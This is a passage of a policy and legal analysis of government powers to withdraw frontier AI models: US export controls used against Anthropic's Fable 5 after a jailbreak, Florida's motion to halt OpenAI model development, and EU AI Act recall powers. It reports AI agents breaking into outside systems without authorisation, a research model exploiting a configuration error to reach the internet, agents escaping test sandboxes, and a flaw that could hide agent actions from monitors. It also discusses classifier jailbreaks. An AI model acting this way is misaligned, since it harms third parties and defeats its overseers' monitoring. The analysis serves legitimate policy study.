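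### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a tool it had developed for other purposes. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine when an American company needs a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most of these requirements are public, but in an "is informed" letter BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule.

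BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that they often come before broader, public restrictions. A chip maker that receives one can hold back a shipment to a named buyer, but Anthropic's letter covered every foreign person in the world.

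Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A BIS regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

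Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the second ground had some factual basis, given reports about the models' ability to support attacks. But the regulation is tied to specific countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against all foreigners regardless of country or purpose. On the first ground, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked for the facts behind the finding about military intelligence.

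### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. An engineer who shows secret designs to a foreign colleague in California may therefore need a licence. But Fable 5 users send requests to a server and receive answers. They never get the model's weights, the billions of numbers that would let them run a copy of it.

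The government's past positions mostly favour Anthropic. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests BIS did not already have that power.

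Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, which is that a foreign laboratory could distill Fable 5 by putting a huge number of questions to it and training its own model on the answers. The laboratory would gain much of the technology without access to the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

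Rozenshtein also raised the theory that the models' answers could themselves be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. Under this theory, the ban's legality therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

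Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the order was public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Critics of the order have the stronger argument under the existing rules, especially for users inside the United States. A court may never decide the question, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

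### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had got past the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. A senior official quoted by IAPP called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

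Officials also had reasons to distrust the company. Another official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, although the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier quarrel over Mythos, in which Anthropic added about 50 organisations to the list of 111 that the government had approved to receive it. One of the additions was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the order was partly a response to suspected access by a China-linked group, which would help explain why it covered Mythos 5 as well as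 the model with the jailbreak. Anthropic said that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's account differs on nearly every point. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. A source told Fox Business that the first call on 12 June contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

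Anthropic later tested this claim and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. All eight models that Anthropic listed, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

The two accounts of the alleged refusal are fairly easy to reconcile. Officials asked for two things, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the repair of its safeguards. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model at any moment, as it did within five hours of receiving the letter, but it chose not to while it thought the danger was minor. It could not have repaired the safeguards in the 90 minutes allowed.

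The seriousness of the jailbreak is harder to establish. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave full access to the stronger model's hacking abilities. Anthropic said the workaround exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. A test that reproduces a handful of results on weaker models shows that those results were not dangerous, but it does not rule out worse results from the same technique.

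Independent opinion leaned towards Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* cites Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, as saying that this kind of information helps defenders far more than attackers. But an official claimed that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. The agency could have confirmed that the jailbreak worked without showing that it gave attackers anything new.

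The answer also determines what the closure achieved. If other public models could do the same things, an attacker could use one of them instead and lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. If Fable 5 had become a route to Mythos's full abilities, the closure denied attackers abilities they could not closely match elsewhere.

### What Anthropic repaired

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

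Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique, which a jailbreaker can change. Even with the same technique, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. Anthropic says that anything that gets through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use and keeps customer data for 30 days, so it may notice repeated attempts.

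The repair made Fable 5 somewhat less useful to programmers. The classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic had set a wide safety margin to let fewer dangerous ones through. The new classifier raises more false alarms during routine programming, though Anthropic did not say how many.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order. That would weaken the claim that the original release was reckless, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

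Anthropic also made promises about its future conduct:

- It will give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

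In a letter of 30 June seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. If the Commerce Department's reading of the export rules is correct, it kept more leverage over Anthropic than Italy's privacy regulator kept over OpenAI. The Italian regulator lost much of its leverage once ChatGPT was running again.

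### Reopening without a complete fix

Anthropic said when it released Fable 5, and again when it restored the model, that making any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It expects people to keep finding minor jailbreaks. By 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the company thought somebody eventually would.

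Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan found many security experts who said no such safeguards were known. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argued that regulation that assumes perfect control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models at all. If the government had kept to its demand for such safeguards, Fable 5 could not have come back. The government settled for a fix to one known jailbreak and a promise to look for others.

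Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned five days before Fable 5. The government was evidently more confident in limiting who could use a model than in filtering what the public could get from it. Restricting a model to vetted users is one of the few precautions that do not depend on preventing jailbreaks, but it does depend on effective vetting, and unauthorised people had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April.

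Whether a partial fix is good enough depends on how much harm the next jailbreak could do, and there was no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
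- how easily an attacker could discover it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's closure would presumably have scored 0. The developer can raise the level at its discretion, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

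A scale of this kind would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. Its weakness is that it measures danger relative to what is already available. As companies release stronger models, the same ability scores lower, and each company can point to its competitors' products. This comparison makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds, but it helps little in judging whether the general level of danger has become too high. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it has not promised to take the model offline.

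### Objections to the procedure

The most common criticism is that nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. The four House members asked what criteria would lead Lutnick to lift the order, who would decide, and whether he had tested other models the same way. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that officials negotiated the terms of release in private, so the next company cannot learn from them.

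There were also few safeguards against a mistake. Even a restaurant owner ordered to close gets written reasons and, on request, a prompt hearing. Anthropic says that the letter it received contained no details of the security concern and that officials gave their evidence only verbally. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review because it did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications. Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

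Many people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defense secretary had publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. The evidence does not prove a political motive, but the government could have answered the accusation much more easily if it had published a standard.

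Other critics objected to the use of export controls. R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that they work only where there are physical chokepoints. This argument is good for software that people can copy, including models with open weights, but weaker for Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off in an evening. The damage to American exports may be a more serious concern. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the sudden withdrawal undermined the government's programme to sell American AI abroad.

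The order still has a reasonable defence. Officials believed that a tool for cyberattacks was open to the public, that its developer would not withdraw it, and that Congress had given them no power designed for such a case. A mistaken closure would deprive customers of the service for some weeks, whereas a successful attack on a bank or power grid might be impossible to undo. American courts have accepted similar reasoning when inspectors close restaurants before a hearing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which is highly critical of what followed, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

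This defence is strongest for the first few days. By 16 June Anthropic's engineers had met officials in Washington and the government had Amazon's report, but the two sides had reached an impasse. From then on the government had time to publish its reasons and its conditions for lifting the order, so urgency no longer explains why it published neither.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly stated that it was not intended to create a mandatory licence.

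On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI became the next company to release a major model, but at the government's request it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model generally. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

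The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already described the order against Anthropic as the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. The government's request that OpenAI wait was harder to refuse because the government had just forced a competitor's best model offline, though the administration can reply that no law required OpenAI to wait and that the company agreed to do so. Mythos 5 is further evidence of de facto licensing, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which partners could have it even after the licence requirement ended.

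The description is therefore fair for that summer's releases, although two companies are a small sample. In one respect, the arrangement gave developers less than a licence would. A nursing home or refinery applying for a permit can read the rules and can usually appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in mid-October which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

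## Florida's request to halt new OpenAI models: arguing that a developer cannot control its product

Florida is asking a judge in open court to act against OpenAI, whereas the Commerce Department closed Anthropic's models with a private letter. On 28 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models until a third party had approved its safeguards. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports his central claim that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. He takes much of his evidence from OpenAI.

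### The June lawsuit

Uthmeier had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in Highlands County, Florida. He was already running a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The lawsuit makes ten claims: four for deceptive or unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for defective products, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

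Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. Altman had promoted one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state disputes this by citing an international study of several companies' chatbots, which found errors in about 45% of answers about world events. That figure is not ChatGPT's own error rate. The state also says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports two more allegations, that the free version has no age check and that OpenAI compressed one model's safety evaluation into a week to launch ahead of Google.

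OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. The company says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage violence, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

On 2 July OpenAI moved the case to federal court because one of the claims relies on a federal children's privacy law. The state replied that it was suing only under Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Judge Aileen Cannon agreed that she had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court in September, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. The dispute over jurisdiction took about ten weeks and did not test the merits of the claims.

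### What the motion asks for

Uthmeier's 49-page motion asks for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the lawsuit continues. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, and Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describe the requests. OpenAI would have to:

- develop no new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved;
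- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop describing ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable;
- stop giving ChatGPT human-like features, such as first-person language;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Existing models would stay available to adults, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an opinionated account mostly sympathetic to the motion. That makes the halt poorly suited to the harms in the June lawsuit, which all involved models already available to the public. A halt on new models would not help someone who gets dangerous advice about drugs from the current one, and it could make things worse if the next version would have handled the question better. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would protect them, but an adult planning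 a shooting could still use it.

A halt on development makes more sense as protection against AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, in at least one case while the company was testing them. An order that covers only released products would come too late to prevent break-ins during testing.

Uthmeier also had a practical reason to leave the existing models alone. Millions of Floridians use ChatGPT, and a judge would hesitate to take it away from all of them before a trial. But he calls ChatGPT an "unacceptably risky product", and that description is hard to reconcile with an order that lets every adult in the state keep using it.

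### Consumer protection and public nuisance

Florida has no agency that licenses AI models, so Uthmeier is relying on general law. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, argues that existing law already covers AI.

The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act lets the state ask a court to stop a misleading or unfair business practice and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The Act suits the requests about advertising and children's data but is a much weaker basis for halting development, because a model still in training has not yet misled a customer.

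Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety. Traditional examples include blocking a road and polluting a river. A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to abate it or pay for its removal. The claim appeals to states because it does not depend on a special statute, a licence or a regulator's standard.

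Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million abatement order against Meta, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, Tom's Hardware reports. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug company Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling prescription opioids. New Mexico's victory is a limited precedent for Florida, because an order to pay for past harm is much less drastic than an order to stop developing a product.

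### The test for a temporary injunction

A Florida court normally hears both sides before it grants a temporary injunction, which makes the procedure slower than a health inspector's closure of a restaurant. The party that wants the order ordinarily has to show four things:

- It is substantially likely to win the lawsuit.
- It will suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- Money or another ordinary legal remedy would not be adequate.
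- The order would serve the public interest.

According to Sutton, the state argues that it must show only a likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm. This argument has some support, because Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce a law that protects the public. The presumption is easier to justify for the consumer protection claims than for an unprecedented halt to research.

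The state's best chance of winning is on its claims about advertising and children's data. OpenAI can point to the notice telling users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but a court could decide that a small notice does not make up for a large advertising campaign. The claims about violence and suicide face stronger resistance. Families and survivors of the Florida State University shooting have brought separate lawsuits, and *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's defence that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. If Florida's courts accepted that ChatGPT is not a product, the state would lose its two product claims but could still win on deception.

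Winning a halt on development would be harder. A temporary injunction is meant to prevent the wrongs alleged in the lawsuit, which Uthmeier filed in June, before the agents' best-known attack came to light in July. The judge could reasonably ask which of the ten claims covers an agent that breaks into a company outside Florida. Public nuisance is the most likely answer, but the state would have to show a threat to the public in Florida.

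Death is an irreparable harm because nobody can compensate the person who died, but the connection between a future model and a future death is much less certain. The state also waited almost four months before asking for urgent relief, though time in federal court accounts for more than half of that delay.

Money would probably not be an adequate remedy. New Mexico's jury found 75,000 violations by Meta, and the same number at Florida's maximum penalty per violation would cost OpenAI $750 million. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report, that the company had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the three months to June, so the penalty would equal less than a week of losses. OpenAI could evidently pay that without changing its plans.

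The public interest is harder to assess. Floridians would keep the models they use now but wait longer for better ones, including any that are safer. OpenAI could lose a great deal if the order turned out to be wrong, and Florida's rules let a judge excuse the state from the bond that a private plaintiff would normally post to cover such a loss.

On these facts, the ordinary test supports limits on advertising and children's data more clearly than it supports a halt on new models. A judge would also have to define the halt precisely enough for OpenAI to obey it, including who the third party is and what counts as a sufficient guardrail. California set a similarly open-ended condition for Cruise, and Cruise never met it.

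### OpenAI's warnings as evidence

Uthmeier presents the motion as something OpenAI has already asked for. Altman had called for the industry to slow down, and Uthmeier treats his remarks to the United Nations as admissions. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Uthmeier as writing that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The allusion describes a company that knows what is safe but cannot resist the competition. That differs from an inability to remediate, which would mean the company had no way to control its product.

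Courts can use a company's own statements against it, and usually find them persuasive because few people make up facts that hurt them. When the owner of the Skyline nursing homes told South Dakota that all his residents were at risk, the state did not need to argue the point. OpenAI's warnings are less specific. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, quotes the motion's claim that AI companies provide a service "without fully knowing how it works". But not knowing how a product works does not prove that it is dangerous. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. AI companies can also benefit from describing their models as extraordinarily powerful, which weakens the usual reason for believing an admission.

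Limetree Bay and Cruise both withheld information from regulators, whereas OpenAI published its warnings. A court that halted OpenAI mainly because of those warnings would also give other AI companies a reason to publish fewer.

The incidents are stronger evidence because they describe what OpenAI's agents actually did. Stan lists several from the motion:

- a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models;
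- an attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers;
- attempts to hack US government websites;
- access to a portal for Australian Medicare statistics.

More evidence appeared after Uthmeier filed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. These cases show that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to stop its agents from acting without authorisation, and has sometimes not noticed.

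Uthmeier's evidence does not establish that OpenAI is worse than its competitors at controlling its models. He also cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies have the problem, the most likely explanation is that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent it. That supports his claim that OpenAI cannot control its product, but weakens the case for an order against OpenAI alone.

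### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped giving the most advanced models in its research systems tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then suspended reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

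The two reasons for the pause were the breach and Astra, a forthcoming model that had not taken part in it. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that it had. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

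OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Detectors now continuously inspect a model's internal activity while it works with tools, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns* quotes the company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

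In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Training resumed on 1 October.

Uthmeier can cite this history as proof that OpenAI cannot control its product. In August the company described new controls meant to prevent any single compromised system from opening a route to the internet. About a month later, one configuration error opened such a route. OpenAI was still installing the controls, which may explain the failure, but it had resumed training before they were all in place.

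OpenAI can answer that it detected the September incident, contained it and repaired the cause in less than two weeks. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The word "trivially" means this conclusion does not rule out harder routes, which a model with Astra's abilities might find.

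The pauses prove that OpenAI can stop training when it wants to, so it could hardly tell a judge that a halt is impossible. They also show that it can fix a particular flaw once it knows about it. But OpenAI has not shown that it can contain its next, more capable model, and each improvement in its models' hacking ability makes that harder. Anthropic was in much the same position when it blocked one known jailbreak in Fable 5 and expected others to appear.

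OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Liu reports that critics of the August pause asked what evidence anyone outside the company could check, and that some suspected the pause was a marketing exercise. The September pause strengthens this objection. Training resumed three days after Uthmeier filed his motion, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced this until 23 October, and Blaze Media still described the pause as current on 6 October. The company says it has repaired the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, though neither organisation had verified the repairs. Even someone who thinks OpenAI is fairly competent could conclude from this that an outsider should approve the next restart.

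### One state acting for everyone

OpenAI responded to the motion by pointing to the pause then under way, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. A spokesperson said the company would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and offered to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry.

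The offer contains the objection that the motion applies to only one company. Blaze Media makes the same complaint, noting that Claude, Gemini, Grok and open-weight models would be unaffected. Customers who wanted newer models could switch to them, and the danger from agents would continue wherever OpenAI's competitors were training theirs. Florida could reply that a prosecutor has to start with some defendant. Forty-two state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June, but Tom's Hardware reported in late August that none of them had sued.

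A deeper difficulty is that keeping new models out of Florida would not fully protect Floridians. OpenAI could comply by blocking users in the state, as it did in Italy, but an agent that escaped during training in another state could still attack a hospital in Miami. To prevent that, the order would have to stop OpenAI from training new models anywhere. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and does not build a separate model for each state, so one county judge in Florida would be setting the pace of its research worldwide. Courts can sometimes order a company to change what it does elsewhere, but the US Constitution limits a state's power over business beyond its borders, and OpenAI would certainly appeal. Altman has separately reserved the argument that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

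The motion was before Judge Heather Beato on 6 October, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. Almost ten weeks after Uthmeier asked for an urgent halt, OpenAI is still free to develop new models without anyone else's approval. Florida's courts can move faster than this. In an unrelated dispute, the Leon County Circuit Court issued its *Order on Emergency Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2024) 18 days after the request.

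## Powers to withdraw an AI model: the EU AI Act and proposals for advanced systems

Florida has no statute on withdrawing an AI model, so its attorney general had to base his case against OpenAI on consumer protection and nuisance law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act. US federal law has no equivalent, although in November the head of Anthropic proposed that Congress create one.

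### From evaluation to recall

Article 93 applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. The Act treats the most capable of them as posing "systemic risk" and gives their makers extra duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on these models (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). The question of which country's regulator is in charge, which undid Italy's fine against OpenAI, should therefore not arise.

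A case could go through five steps:

1. The Commission asks the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.
4. If the provider offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
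5. Otherwise the Commission can request that the provider meet its general duties (mostly documentation and copyright), reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Withdrawal stops new supply. A recall also aims at copies that customers already have.

The Commission can skip the dialogue, which is optional in the text of Article 93 on ai-act-law.eu. It must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests measures to reduce a risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, the more drastic measure, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

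The Act also gives the provider a chance to be heard first, normally for at least 10 working days, unless the matter is too urgent.

### Penalties and first use

If a provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million, but in a close race it might prefer to pay and keep its best model on sale for a few more months.

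The Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time applies to few of the most dangerous models, because developers have released nearly all of their strongest ones since August 2025.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI but strengthened the AI Office. The office now supervises products built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the model and the product, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the regulation's preamble, the Commission should give the office enough permanent expert staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people.

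The office first used its new powers on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of questions about safety and security, reportedly to some of the leading developers, and another about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies. Such questions belong to the first of the five steps, but they may still be useful because the EU had been relying on what companies chose to publish. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, quotes European Parliament member Brando Benifei complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

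### When the provider has no remedy to offer

Article 93 has no rule for a provider that wants to reduce a risk but does not know how. Such a provider cannot offer an effective measure for the Commission to make binding. The Commission could request one anyway, but it probably could not fine the provider for failing to comply. Fines require intent or negligence, and it is hard to call a provider negligent for failing to do what nobody knows how to do.

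That leaves restriction, withdrawal and recall. A provider can nearly always stop offering a model. Justice Marshall made a similar point about power plants, observing that one unable to meet a pollution limit can shut down. An honest provider that cannot fix the problem could therefore face the most severe measure without having done anything wrong. The same can happen to a mine operator under American coal-mining law.

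The Commission may well settle for less. A provider that cannot remove a hazard can still offer measures such as more monitoring or a filter for known jailbreaks. An understaffed office has an obvious reason to accept, since a binding commitment closes the case. Article 93 does not mention reopening a case if the measures fail, though the Commission could presumably start a new one.

EU law deals with missing safeguards more directly in one narrow area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for this and any other system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the amending regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent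 the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider whose state-of-the-art filter still fails too often would apparently have to keep the system off the market.

The EU could write the same rule for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but that would be a much bigger step. An image generator is still useful if it can't make pictures of naked people, whereas the skills that let a model attack software are largely the ones programmers pay for.

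### Proposals in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law gives the state no power to withdraw a model. A developer that published an honest plan, followed it and still ended up with a dangerous model would not have broken the law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

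Anthropic's chief executive would go much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them in some detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it in-house, as well as when they release it.
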